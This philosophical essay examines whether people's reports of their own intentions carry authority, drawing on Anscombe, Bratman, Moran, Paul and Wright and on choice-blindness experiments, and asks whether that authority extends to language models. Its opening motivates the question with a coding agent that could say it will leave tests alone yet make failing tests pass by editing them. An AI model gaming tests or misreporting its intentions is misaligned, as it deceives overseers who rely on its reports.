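# The authority of an agent's reports about its own intentions, and whether it extends to language models

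## Intentions, self-reports and the presumption that they are accurate

First-person authority means that others accept a person's sincere statements about their own mind unless they find a reason to doubt them. Suppose a man tells a colleague, "I intend to resign on Friday." She may be surprised, argue with him or ask why, but she will not normally ask how he knows. She assumes that he does intend to resign, and starts to wonder who will take over his projects.

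Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce sentences of the same kind. When companies run a model as an agent, it writes commands, other software carries them out, and the model receives the results and writes more commands. An agent assigned to repair a program that fails its automatic tests may write "I intend to leave the tests unmodified" before it starts. The person in charge has reason to care whether that is true, since an agent can also make a failing test pass by editing the test without fixing the program. What entitles that person to believe the sentence? When a colleague states an intention, the answer seems so obvious that it is hard to put into words, yet philosophers disagree about it, and it may not apply to the model.

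### What an intention is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from three uses of the word: intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. A man who means to resign on Friday has an intention for the future. On Thursday night he prints a letter with the intention of resigning. On Friday he hands it over intentionally, rather than leaving it by accident in a pile of other papers. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* shaped the modern debate, thought it implausible that the word changes its meaning from one use to the next.

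Most philosophers now treat intention as a state of mind and explain the other uses of the word in terms of that state. Their best evidence is that people can intend things they have done nothing about, as when a reviewer intends to write a review but hasn't opened the book. A minority, following Anscombe, hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. That view has trouble with negative intentions, because someone who intends not to get hit by a car on the walk home is not on the way to doing any particular thing. The agent's sentence about the tests has the same negative form.

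An intention is also more than a desire, even a strong one. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1984) points out that he can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, even though he knows he cannot do both. It would be irrational to intend both, because intentions, unlike desires, must be consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs.

The difference between an intention and a prediction is harder to state because people express both in the same words. "I am going to miss the train" is usually a prediction, while "I am going to take the later train" usually expresses an intention. A prediction rests on evidence that the thing will happen. A man who intends to resign on Friday has reasons for resigning, such as his boss or his commute, but these are not, or not mainly, evidence that he will do it. If he then fails to resign out of inertia,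 on Anscombe's view the mistake is in what he did, not in his judgment. Still, many philosophers think that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Paul Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not." A possible counterexample is a forgetful person who intends to post the bills on the way to work but, knowing herself, does not believe that she will.

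So the colleague learns something about the speaker's present state of mind and has some reason to expect his desk to be empty on Monday. If the speaker changes his mind on Thursday and comes in on Monday, that does not make what he said earlier in the week false. A failure to act is evidence against the original statement only to the extent that it isn't explained by something else, such as second thoughts, forgetting or a locked door.

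Bratman thinks intentions are worth having because of their role in planning. People settle questions about the future in advance, sometimes by choosing between equally attractive options when their desires and beliefs alone would not have picked one. Once the man has settled on Friday, the question of whether to resign is closed unless something reopens it. He now has to decide how to word the letter and whom to tell first, and he can't also agree to run Monday's meeting. *Rational Planning Agency*, a later statement of the view, describes plans as posing problems of means, filtering the solutions and guiding action.

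Bratman's demand for consistency is that an agent's intentions be strongly consistent, relative to the agent's beliefs. This means that all the intentions could fit into one overall plan that is consistent with those beliefs, or roughly, that the agent could carry out the whole plan if the beliefs were true. The defence of this demand is practical, since plans that fail it coordinate badly. Critics answer that the usefulness of a habit of consistency does not make every breach of it irrational, and some critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy call the supposed requirements a myth. This dispute is about what people ought to do. It largely leaves intact the description of what they actually do, because people who have formed an intention do tend to stop deliberating and plan around it.

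An agent's conduct often leaves its intention open. Suppose a man is paid to pump water into a house, and he keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He poisons the household intentionally, though he intends only to fill the cistern and collect his pay. In an example from Bratman, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, knowing that the machines make it impossible to hit both targets. He tries for both to improve his chances, and hits one intentionally. If he had intended to hit that target, then by symmetry he would have intended to hit the other too, and his intentions would have been inconsistent even though his strategy was sensible. Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally while intending something slightly different. An observer who sees only the target that was hit, or only the edited test file, therefore can't tell what the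 agent intended, which is a reason to ask the agent.

### First-person authority

A person's report of his own intentions has an authority that nobody else's report of them has. *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves* (Winokur 2021) takes an example from the philosopher David Finkelstein. Your friend Max tells you that he intends to do something, and his wife Sarah ascribes the same intention to him. You might wonder whether Sarah is right about what Max intends, but it does not occur to you that Max himself might be wrong.

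Any judgement or statement of the form "I intend to do X" is a self-ascription of intention. It is an avowal when the speaker makes it sincerely and without relying on evidence about himself. The resigning man, for example, did not infer from his own behaviour that he was about to leave. He also doesn't normally have to give anyone grounds for what he says. You can ask how I know that you are expecting a postal order, but Crispin Wright observes in *Replies Part II* that asking how I know that I am expecting one is commonly said to make no sense. Hearers also accept an avowal by default. It is hard even to describe a situation in which they would believe the speaker was sincere and still wonder whether what he said about his own mind was true.

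Some statements about oneself lack these marks. Winokur discusses Matthew Parrott's case of a man who says he believes that someone in his department is out to get him. He bases this report on his therapist's diagnosis of paranoia and on having caught himself watching his colleagues furtively. His evidence is good, but he gets no special deference because he is speaking about himself as an outsider would.

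The mark concerning reasons is the least secure. Barz (2023) says in *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority* that "How do you know?" is always a legitimate question. A woman with toothache can reply that she feels it. Someone who believes that staying late at parties brings bad luck can describe the dread she feels when she imagines staying. He is probably right that people can often find an answer if pressed. But hearers accept most statements of intention without waiting for one, which is all that acceptance by default requires.

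Authority does not require infallibility. A person is infallible about her mental states if she cannot be mistaken about them, and few if any philosophers now claim this for mental states in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives a counterexample in which Kate wrongly believes that she distrusts her mother because her therapist told her so. People's reports about their mental states can still have authority despite such cases, because a hearer can accept a statement by default while recognizing that it could be false.

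Private access is a way of finding out about one's own mind that nobody else can use. Introspection could be private and still work badly, and Doyle (2021), in *There's Something About Authority*, compares such introspection to an unreliable witness who will speak only to you. Someone could also deny that people have any such private method and still grant that they speak with authority. On Doyle's analysis, private access belongs to a person's faculties, while authority belongs to what the person says.

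A speaker is sincere if he says what he believes to be true. If the man is bluffing to get a raise, his statement is insincere and not an avowal. But he might also be sincere and wrong, because he makes this resolution every spring and has never really decided to go. Evidence that a speaker is not lying is therefore not, by itself, evidence that he is right.

### The presumption and what defeats it

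The presumption of accuracy entitles a hearer to accept, without further evidence, a speaker's statement about what the speaker now intends, unless the hearer has a defeater. A defeater is evidence that removes this entitlement, either for one statement or for a whole class of them.

Stated this way, the presumption may not set self-ascriptions apart from other claims. Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle lets people accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to, and that includes a stranger's remark that the train is cancelled. Doyle thinks the difference lies in what it takes to overturn the presumption. If I tell you that our friend Tom is upset because the Houston Astros lost, and you know that Tom doesn't care about baseball, that is enough for you to disbelieve me. But if I never drink coffee and tell you that I want a cup, Doyle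 argues that you need both evidence that I am wrong and evidence for an explanation of how I went wrong about my own mind, such as that I am drunk, self-deceived, or pretending in order to fit in.

Barz replies with a version of Eric Schwitzgebel's case of Ralph, a professor who says he believes that men and women are equally intelligent, but whose treatment of women makes it plain that he does not. In this version, the evidence fits lip service and self-deception equally well, so nobody has a specific explanation of Ralph's error. Doyle's rule would therefore oblige everyone to go on accepting what he says. If the rule required only that some explanation exist, it would add nothing, because every error has a cause.

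This looks right as an objection to a strict requirement. But part of Doyle's idea still holds, because a hearer who knows why Ralph misdescribes himself also knows which of his other statements to doubt. If he is guarding his reputation, what he says he wants for lunch is as reliable as ever, whereas if he is drunk, perhaps nothing he says tonight is reliable.

Barz does not dispute the default itself either. He shares the intuition that hearers may take testimony on trust, but objects that nobody has shown that the default applies only to talk about oneself. A stricter view of testimony requires hearers to have some positive evidence before they believe anyone. If that view is correct, people must earn their authority about their intentions, through a record of reliability or something like it, and a new kind of speaker starts without that authority.

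Most defeaters concern the speaker's state or motives. He may be lying, misspeaking, unable to think clearly, or using a word he doesn't understand. Wright mentions self-deception and priming, in which an earlier cue shapes a person's judgement without their noticing. The speaker's actions can also be defeaters. If the man who says he intends to resign on Friday signs up on Wednesday for a two-year training scheme, and shows no sign of having changed his mind, his colleague should start to doubt that he ever had the intention.

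A reason to doubt a whole class of statements would have to be more general. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson offered one in 1977. In one of their studies, people said they preferred a product for its quality, although the products were identical and their position had apparently influenced the choice. This is a good reason to distrust people's accounts of what caused their decisions, but not their statements about what they have decided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson later accepted that the argument had limits of this sort.

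Philosophers give different explanations of why hearers are entitled to presume that a speaker's reports of their own intentions are accurate. Some say the speaker is better placed to know, others appeal to the rules of a shared linguistic practice, and Wright has explored the idea that an agent's own judgement about what they intend partly determines what they intend.

### How a language model comes to write "I intend"

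A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. In pretraining, engineers gradually adjust the weights so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. That text contains many statements of intention, some of them sincere, some fictional and some lies. A model that has learned to predict it will continue "I intend to" in fitting ways, but this doesn't show whether the model intends anything.

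Developers narrow the model's behaviour through post-training. They adjust the weights further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task and the training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores come from human raters, other models or automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Post-training also gives the model its usual persona, the character it writes as, which is typically a helpful assistant. Developers can use different examples and standards to reward what this assistant says about its plans and what it does in a task, and the procedure does not guarantee that the two will agree.

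A model's weights normally stay fixed while someone uses it. The model works from the text in its context, which includes instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier commands and whatever the model has already written. It assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. Software picks one according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the context and runs the model again. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same request can produce "I intend to leave the tests unmodified" on one run and a different plan on the next. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and a statement of intention may appear in the reasoning as well as in the answer. Once written, the statement is part of the context and may or may not influence the commands that follow.

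A language model turns input text into output probabilities by computing long lists of numbers, called internal activations, layer after layer. Researchers can record and alter these activations during a run more precisely than anyone can record or alter activity in a human brain. They can therefore test whether a model's statement about what it will do depends on any of the activations that also influence what it does.

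With the same weights, a model can write as a pirate, a hostile negotiator or an anxious customer, depending on its instructions, and each character can state its own plans. Even a claim about which speaker "I" refers to therefore needs an argument.

When a person states an intention, hearers rely on background knowledge so familiar that they hardly notice it. A man who says he intends to resign on Friday will usually turn down work for the following month, look puzzled if someone puts him on next year's rota, and give the same answer when somebody else asks him tomorrow. If he stays after all, he will have some explanation. The response profile of a kind of agent is the pattern of judgements, words and acts it tends to produce across circumstances. People believe a colleague without investigating his response profile because they have dealt with human beings all their lives. The person who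 reads the agent's sentence about the tests understands the words equally well but knows much less about what usually goes with them, such as whether the model would state the same plan if the question were worded differently, or would still leave the tests alone once every honest repair had failed.

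## How people know what they intend, and how often they are wrong

When a man tells a colleague that he intends to resign on Friday, the colleague doesn't ask how he knows. Philosophers disagree about how he knows, and the answer matters to anyone who relies on what he says. If he worked out his intention from his own behaviour, he could have misread the behaviour. He has much less to get wrong if he knows what he intends because he has just decided it.

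### Inner detection and self-interpretation

The simplest account of how people know what they intend is that they look inward and find the intention there. In David Armstrong's mechanical version, one process in the brain scans other states of the same brain and, when it works properly, causes true beliefs about them, much as eyesight causes true beliefs about furniture. The scanner and the intention are separate, connected only as cause and effect. So the scanner could break down, leaving people sincerely convinced of an intention they don't have, or unaware of one they do have.

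If people do have such a scanner, an injury should sometimes destroy it and spare everything else. Alex Byrne makes a point of this kind in his half of Byrne and Boyle (2011), *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, a pair of opposing papers. Some patients should reason normally and know what they believe, but have to find out what they want as an observer would, perhaps by noticing what they put in the shopping basket. Such patients do not seem to exist. This isn't conclusive, since the scanner might share so much machinery with ordinary reasoning that nothing could damage it alone, but then it is less clear what makes it a separate sense. Anscombe had a different worry. She noticed that when people remember having meant to do something, they recall at most a few scraps of thought, which do not add up to an intention.

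In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that people learn about themselves much as they learn about each other, from what they do and say. The man has heard himself complain about his boss and caught himself reading job advertisements at lunch. He has more evidence than his colleague because he is always there and can also attend to what he says silently to himself.

Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, defends a modern version of this. He accepts that people can introspect perceptions and images, including their own inner speech, but denies that they can introspect attitudes such as intentions. On his account, the man learns what he intends by applying to himself the faculty he uses to read other people's minds. The words "Friday, then" go through his head, along with a picture of his boss's face, and he interprets them as signs that he has decided. Because the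 interpretation is fast and unconscious, it seems to him that he simply knows. Peters, reviewing Carruthers's later book *The Opacity of Mind*, notes that the claim covers conscious decisions as well as intentions.

If Carruthers is right, people should be wrong about their intentions when the cues mislead them, and feel just as sure as when they are right. Their authority about their own intentions would also be a matter of degree. Max would usually know what he intends better than his wife Sarah does, because he has more of the evidence, but she might sometimes know better.

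### Knowing by deciding

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), thinks that an account of this kind leaves out the person's own part in deciding what he intends. When asked whether he intends to resign, the man normally thinks about the job and the commute rather than examining himself, and answers the question of whether to resign. Philosophers call a question about one's own mind transparent when one can answer it by answering a question about something else. Gareth Evans's example was belief. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts as if they had asked whether there will be one. On Moran's view, once the man reaches a conclusion about whether to resign, he has made up his mind and has no further fact about himself to look up.

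This fits belief better than intention, because the reasons for and against an action often don't settle what someone intends. Byrne gives the example of mixing vodka and orange juice. Neither order is better, but he easily knows he intends to start with the vodka. A woman who knows she ought to go to bed can also know that she intends to watch another episode.

Donald Davidson tried to account for people like her by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. As Hossein Khani explains in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, she can judge that bed is better in light of all her reasons and still make an "all-out", or unconditional, judgement in favour of the episode. Davidson identified the intention with the all-out judgement. Bratman objected that someone can intend one of two things while judging neither more desirable, as in cases like the vodka.

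Byrne thinks people work out what they intend by asking what they will do, rather than what would be best. Someone who believes "I will go to the dinner party" infers "I intend to go to the dinner party". This looks like a bad general rule, because people often expect to do things they don't intend to do. A student who skipped the lectures believes that he will fail the exam, but he doesn't intend to fail it. A runner expects to wear down her shoes in the marathon, and a bomber pilot expects to kill civilians near the factory he is aiming at. Adding "intentionally" to the premise doesn't help, since someone can intend to trip unintentionally and try to do so by walking along looking at the sky.

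Byrne's remedy is that people don't infer that they intend to do something when they think their belief that they will do it rests on evidence. The student has evidence that he will fail, so he doesn't conclude that he intends to. The dinner guest can conclude that he intends to go, because he has settled on going and his belief that he will go doesn't rest on evidence about himself. This also explains why the method works only for one's own intentions. Anyone who believes that André is about to step on an ant believes it on evidence, so it would be rash to conclude that he intends to.

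*The transparency of intention* (Paul, 2015) rejects both Moran's proposal and Byrne's, and a handout from an MIT seminar on self-knowledge the same year lists its objections. People are most likely to say "I intend to" when they would hesitate to say "I will", as in "I intend to get petrol on the way home, although I might forget." The speaker doesn't quite believe that she will get petrol, so Byrne's method, which starts from a belief about what one will do, can't show her that she intends to. Side effects are a worse problem. A runner believes she will wear down her shoes because she intends to run and running wears down shoes. To recognise that she only predicts this wear and doesn't intend it, she must already know that she intends to run, which the method was supposed to tell her. Some nervous people also believe, without evidence, that they are about to trip, and the method would wrongly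 imply that they intend to.

The examples of the petrol and the forgetful person with bills to post have force only if someone can intend to do something without believing they will do it. *Why Cognitivism?* reviews the usual arguments that intention requires this belief and rejects them all. One argument is that people express intentions and predictions in the same words, such as "I am going to". But people also use those words for other attitudes, as when a five-year-old expresses a wish by announcing "I am going to be prime minister".

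Paul's own account distinguishes a decision, which happens at a particular moment, from an intention, which is a state that may last for weeks. The man thinks "That's settled, I'll resign on Friday", and by thinking it he commits himself, rather as someone makes a promise by saying "I promise". He knows that he has decided because he did so consciously. Deciding to do something normally produces the intention to do it, so he can conclude that he intends to resign. Paul counts this as a version of Ryle's approach because the decision serves as evidence, though normally only the man himself has that evidence.

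A decision can be misleading evidence of an intention. A man who resolves every spring to leave his job may decide sincerely and yet never acquire a state that shapes his plans. Paul allows that such a history can outweigh the decision as evidence, even for the man himself.

Carruthers doubts that there are conscious decisions. He thinks the silent sentence "I'll resign on Friday" is only inner speech, and that whatever settles the matter happens unconsciously. Paul replies that no earlier decision has to lie behind the sentence, just as a promise doesn't have to exist before someone makes it. But Paul's reply doesn't explain how the man tells deciding from daydreaming, since the same words could run through his head in either case.

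In *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do*, Peacocke (2018) argues that people can control which attitude they take up in conscious thought, and that they know what they are doing when they do it intentionally. They can therefore know their attitude through this control rather than from evidence. This does not apply to thoughts that arrive uninvited. A parent who finds the words "my son will never be good at math" in her head may wonder whether she believes them. By the same reasoning, a man who catches himself thinking "I'm leaving" during a bad meeting may not yet know whether he intends to.

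The decision-based account explains the vodka, the late-night episode and the petrol, which counts considerably in its favour. It explains less well the intentions that people drift into out of habit. For those, Paul appeals to other evidence, and the man's position is closer to his colleague's.

### Authority without self-inspection

Anscombe thought it was a mistake to look for evidence. She held that people know "without observation" what they are doing intentionally, and Byrne extends the point to what they are going to do. Someone who intends to paint a wall yellow tomorrow knows without observation that she will paint it, though she doesn't know in that way that the wall will still be standing. This account describes an agent's position well, but it doesn't explain how anyone could know what will happen without evidence, and it explains little about how a person could be wrong about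 the intention itself.

Dorit Bar-On compares avowals to winces and groans. A man who groans isn't reporting something he has found out, and nobody asks him for his grounds. When he says "I intend to resign", he is likewise expressing the intention itself. Unlike a groan, though, his sentence can be true or false. On Bar-On's view, as *Why Cognitivism?* describes it, the act of speaking expresses the intention, while the sentence expresses a proposition that other people can deny or reason from.

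On this view, it isn't puzzling that he has no evidence to offer. But he can express an intention only if he has one. When a man sincerely says that he intends to resign but has no such intention, something else produced the words, perhaps a wish to feel resolute. We can't learn from the comparison with groans how often that happens.

In *First Person Authority* (1984), Davidson explained a speaker's authority about his own beliefs by what a hearer must do to interpret him. Suppose a man tells a woman "I believe the bank is closed", and both know that he holds the sentence "The bank is closed" true. She still has to work out what he means by "bank", and she relies on what would be a difficult inference if she spelled it out, while he does not. She also couldn't begin to interpret him without assuming that he generally uses his words in a regular way, because the things he applies them to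 are her best clue to their meaning. So in treating him as a speaker, she presumes that he usually knows what he means, and therefore what he believes. Davidson accepted that a speaker can still be wrong about what his own words mean, since their meaning depends partly on the clues he has given to others.

Critics object that a speaker seems to keep his authority even with a hearer who uses every word exactly as he does. The argument is also weaker for intention than for belief. If a speaker knows what "I intend to resign" means, and knows that he holds it true, he knows that he believes he intends to resign, but he could still lack the intention. Davidson might answer that hearers make sense of a person's words and deeds together, and couldn't do so if the two rarely matched. That seems right, but then the presumption depends on how well they match, which psychologists can measure.

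### Defending a choice one did not make

People who doubt self-reports usually start with Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In its best-known study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the experimenters suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour from general ideas about why people do such things, and so explain it little better than an observer would.

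The shoppers knew which pair they had chosen, but people can be misled about that too. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a Swedish experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

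In 354 such trials, participants noticed the swap at once only 46 times, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they said afterwards they had noticed raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. The similarity of the two faces made no difference, but participants with unlimited time to choose noticed somewhat more often.

Most participants went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real choices. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account without intending to deceive. Other explanations still fitted the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped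 photograph looked solemn.

*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports much the same result with jam and tea. People tried two samples and chose one. The researchers then secretly switched the contents and asked them to try the chosen sample again and explain their preference. Tasters noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or between the smells of mango and Pernod, they noticed no more than half.

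Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness, and take it as a warning against tying the technical concept of intention too closely to common sense. The warning is reasonable, but the errors concerned a choice made a few seconds earlier, with nothing at stake. The experiments give no reason to doubt a participant who says "I'm going to point to the one on the left" and then points to it. They do undermine the assumption that people keep a clear record of what they have decided and would notice a departure from it. Someone who is given the wrong plan and told it is her own may well defend it.

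In a later experiment by the same group, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked people during a Swedish general election how they intended to vote and had them fill in a survey on the main issues. The researchers then secretly altered the answers to favour the opposing coalition and asked participants to justify them. Participants caught no more than 22 per cent of the alterations. When asked again about their voting intentions, as many as 48 per cent were willing to consider switching sides, whereas opinion polls had put at most 10 per cent of voters in that group. Those who shifted had probably reported their intentions correctly the first time, but held them on weaker grounds than they supposed, and the experimenters made them less firm.

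The clearest example of a mistake about a present intention comes from neurology. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain to control his epilepsy, and his speech depended on the left half. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga flashed the command "walk" where only the right half could receive it, and the patient got up and began to leave. When someone asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. He apparently did not know about the command, and he had supplied a sensible purpose and believed it.

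Evidence of confabulation is central to Carruthers's case. If people can interpret themselves without noticing, then feeling that they simply know what they intend doesn't prove that they aren't interpreting. Carruthers is right about that, but the split-brain case doesn't show that people normally learn their intentions by interpreting themselves, because the operation had removed the patient's ordinary route from the half of the brain that started the walk to the half that spoke.

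His answer was false when he gave it, but it may have become true. Paul points out that taking oneself to have an intention strengthens the tendency to act on it, so after saying he was going for a Coke, he may well have gone to get one. Wright goes further and holds that an agent's own judgement partly determines what the agent intends.

### Stated intentions and later behaviour

Most research on whether people do what they say they intend comes from the Theory of Planned Behavior, a theory in social psychology that treats intention as the immediate cause of action. Researchers ask people how strongly they intend to do something, such as exercise, and later record how much they did it. Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner combined many such studies in 2001 and found an average correlation of .47, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring .47 gives .22, so differences in stated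 intention account for about 22 per cent of the differences in behaviour.

A correlation between intentions and behaviour doesn't show that the intentions produced the behaviour, because people who exercised last year are likely both to intend to exercise this year and to do it. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran therefore collected 47 experimental tests in which a treatment had changed people's intentions relative to a control group. On average the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour by 0.36. Changing what people say they intend does change what they do, but by little more than half as much.

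These figures measure how often people do what they said they intended to do, which is different from how often they are wrong about their intentions. Suppose the man is still at his desk on Monday. He may never have intended to resign, and have said on Tuesday that he was leaving because he was angry. He may have intended to resign on Tuesday but changed his mind on Thursday, when his boss offered him a raise. Or he may have intended to resign right up to Friday afternoon, but failed to hand in his letter. His statement was false only if he never had the intention. A survey that recorded only what he said on Tuesday and whether he resigned would not distinguish these cases, and neither would a test that compared what a language model says it will do with what it then does.

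His actions in the meantime help to show whether he lost the intention or never had it. If he drafted the letter and turned down work for the following month, he had the intention and something later undid it. If he did nothing like that and can't say what changed his mind, his original statement looks doubtful. The delay matters too, because he is less likely to change his mind in an hour than in a month.

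If he never had the intention, the colleague has reason not to believe that statement, and perhaps others he makes when he is angry. If he changed his mind or lost his nerve, she can still believe him about what he intends when he speaks, but she would be unwise to hire his replacement before he has left.

According to Paul, people seldom turn out to have been wrong about what they intended because they can so easily change their minds. Someone who says he believes the ice is safe and then refuses to step on it owes an explanation, because nobody can reasonably drop a belief without new evidence. But people often drop plans without any new reason, so when someone doesn't do what he said he intended, a change of mind is usually a better explanation than a mistaken report.

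A problem with this defence is that if nearly any false statement of intention can pass for a change of mind, people will catch few errors however many there are. A better reason for confidence is that most statements of intention concern the next few minutes or hours, and people generally carry these out, as when someone says she is going to put the kettle on. The surveys tend to ask about things like exercise and diet, which people are known for putting off.

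## Wright's account: intentions fixed partly by the agent's own judgement

Gazzaniga's patient was wrong about why he had stood up, but saying that he was going to get a Coke may have led him to intend to get one. Crispin Wright's account of intention leaves room for a closer connection, in which the patient had this intention as soon as he judged that he had it, because his judgement made it true.

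Wright is mainly interested in ordinary cases. When the man tells his colleague that he intends to resign, his judgement that he has this intention normally helps to make it true, rather than being a discovery about himself. If that is right, it explains why he can answer without evidence and why she is entitled to believe him. But people can be wrong about their own intentions, so Wright also has to explain how such a judgement can be false.

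### Colour and shape

Some facts depend on how people respond. Whether a joke is funny depends, at least roughly, on whether people would laugh at it, and whether a smell is nauseating depends on whether it would make people feel sick. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of university course notes, uses examples like these to introduce response-dependent concepts, a term that Mark Johnston coined in 1989. A concept is response-dependent if how certain subjects respond under stated conditions partly determines what the concept correctly applies to. It is judgement-dependent if the response is a judgement that the concept applies.

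The contrast goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them, whereas Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious. Evidence that piety and divine love go together would not settle their disagreement, since both already accept that. Wright raises the same question about ordinary properties such as colour. When people look carefully, their judgements about colour generally match the colours. Wright asks whether people are detecting something that was already settled or whether their judgements settle what counts as red.

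For colour, Wright sides with Euthyphro. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, he starts from the ordinary conditions for judging a colour. The surface is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, the observer has normal eyesight and is paying attention, and the light is like that outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. It is hard to make sense of a tomato looking red to everyone in those conditions and not being red. A man in a dark garage can still be wrong about the colour of a car. Tomatoes would not change colour if everyone went colour-blind tomorrow, because the judgements that count are those of observers as they actually are.

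Shape is different, because the conditions for judging an object's shape well already assume some facts about that shape. To judge that something is pear-shaped, an observer has to see it from several sides, and walking round it helps only if it keeps its shape in the meantime. Several people could avoid this problem by looking from different sides at the same moment. The deeper problem is that measurement provides a separate test of shape. Anyone can check whether a figure is square by measuring its sides and angles. People learned from experience that careful looking agrees with careful measuring, and they might have learned the opposite. Wright concludes that people's visual judgements detect shapes rather than determine them.

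### Why intention is puzzling

An intention resembles a character trait in some ways and a headache in others. In *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception*, Hossein Khani uses an example of Wright's to show how much a single intention can require. A landowner intends to prosecute, at the earliest possible date, anyone who trespasses on his land. He may have to deal with hikers, poachers, a neighbour's teenage son and countless others, and he has thought about hardly any of them. Wright calls this feature "indefinite fecundity". He also compares intentions to dispositions. Whether someone has a particular intention, like whether they are brave, depends on an open-ended range of things they would do.

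Yet the landowner knows what he intends as easily as he knows that his head hurts. Nobody knows in that way that they are brave. A man who has never been in danger should wait to see how he acts in it before concluding that he is brave.

Looking inward doesn't seem to explain how the landowner knows. Perhaps the words "anyone who trespasses" went through his head, along with a picture of a broken fence. These fit both a policy of prosecuting the postman who takes a short cut across the lawn and a policy of leaving him alone. The landowner could interpret the words and the picture, but then he would need to know what his interpretation required, and the same problem would arise again. Wright takes this argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. It goes further than Anscombe's remark that people remember only scraps of thought when they recall an intention, because even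 a complete record of the landowner's thoughts would not settle what he has to do about the postman.

The argument works against the idea that people read their intentions off something in consciousness, but it is less clear that it works against Armstrong's scanner. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* suggests that a reliable mechanism could produce correct beliefs about people's minds without giving them anything to interpret. So Wright needs to show that his own proposal is better, since he can't rely on eliminating the alternatives.

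### The provisional equation

Wright states the proposal as what he calls a provisional equation:

If the C-conditions hold, then S intends to do X if and only if S judges that S intends to do X.

The C-conditions are Wright's conditions for a best judgement about one's own intentions. S must have the necessary concepts, including the concept of intention, must attend to the question of what he or she intends, and must not be self-deceived or in some similar state. Under these conditions, the "if and only if" rules out both mistaken judgements and hidden intentions. If the man judges that he intends to resign, he does intend to, and if he intends to resign, he judges that he does.

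The position of the C-conditions matters. Putting them on the right-hand side, with the judgement, would give: S intends to do X if and only if (if the C-conditions hold, then S judges that S intends to do X). Suppose it is Thursday evening and the man is engrossed in a football match. He isn't attending to what he intends, so the C-conditions do not hold. Logicians usually read "if P, then Q" as a material conditional, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. Since the C-conditions do not hold, the statement in brackets is true. The "if and only if" then makes the left-hand side true, so the man intends to resign.

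He probably does intend X, but the reasoning doesn't depend on what X is. The same steps would show that he intends to join the navy and that he intends to stay in his present job until he is seventy. An inattentive person would intend everything. Wright puts the C-conditions outside the biconditional, so nothing follows about what the man intends while he is watching football.

One could try to keep the conditions inside by reading the inner "if" as a claim about what the man *would* judge if he did attend. This avoids the navy example but runs into a problem that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Johnston. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room, and it turns green when an observer turns on the light to see its colour. It was red in the dark, even though an observer in good light would have judged it green.

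Something similar can happen with intentions. If someone asks a man who has been drifting for months whether he intends to resign, he may make up his mind on the spot. Until then he had no such intention, although it was already true that he would judge that he had one if he considered the question. Wright's version compares the man's intention with his judgement only when he is considering the question.

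People attend to very few of their intentions at any moment, and the man presumably still intends to resign while watching the football. If his judgement fixes what he intends only under the C-conditions, something else must fix it the rest of the time. Wright allows for this in *Replies Part II*, noting that on such a model people's responses determine only part of what a concept applies to.

### Four tests

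The provisional equation could be true simply because people are very good at detecting their intentions. Wright therefore requires it to pass four tests before concluding that judgement fixes intention.

The match between judgement and fact must be knowable a priori, which means that anyone who has the concept can tell that it holds by thinking about it, without doing research. Shape fails this test, because we know only from experience that looking agrees with measuring. Intention would fail too if people knew their intentions through a mechanism in the brain, as with Armstrong's scanner. The match between what they intend and what they judge they intend would then depend on how well the mechanism worked, and scientists would have to find that out.

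The C-conditions must also be substantial. Anyone can say in advance that people judge shapes correctly when they are in whatever state that requires, but this is trivial and doesn't show whether shape depends on judgement.

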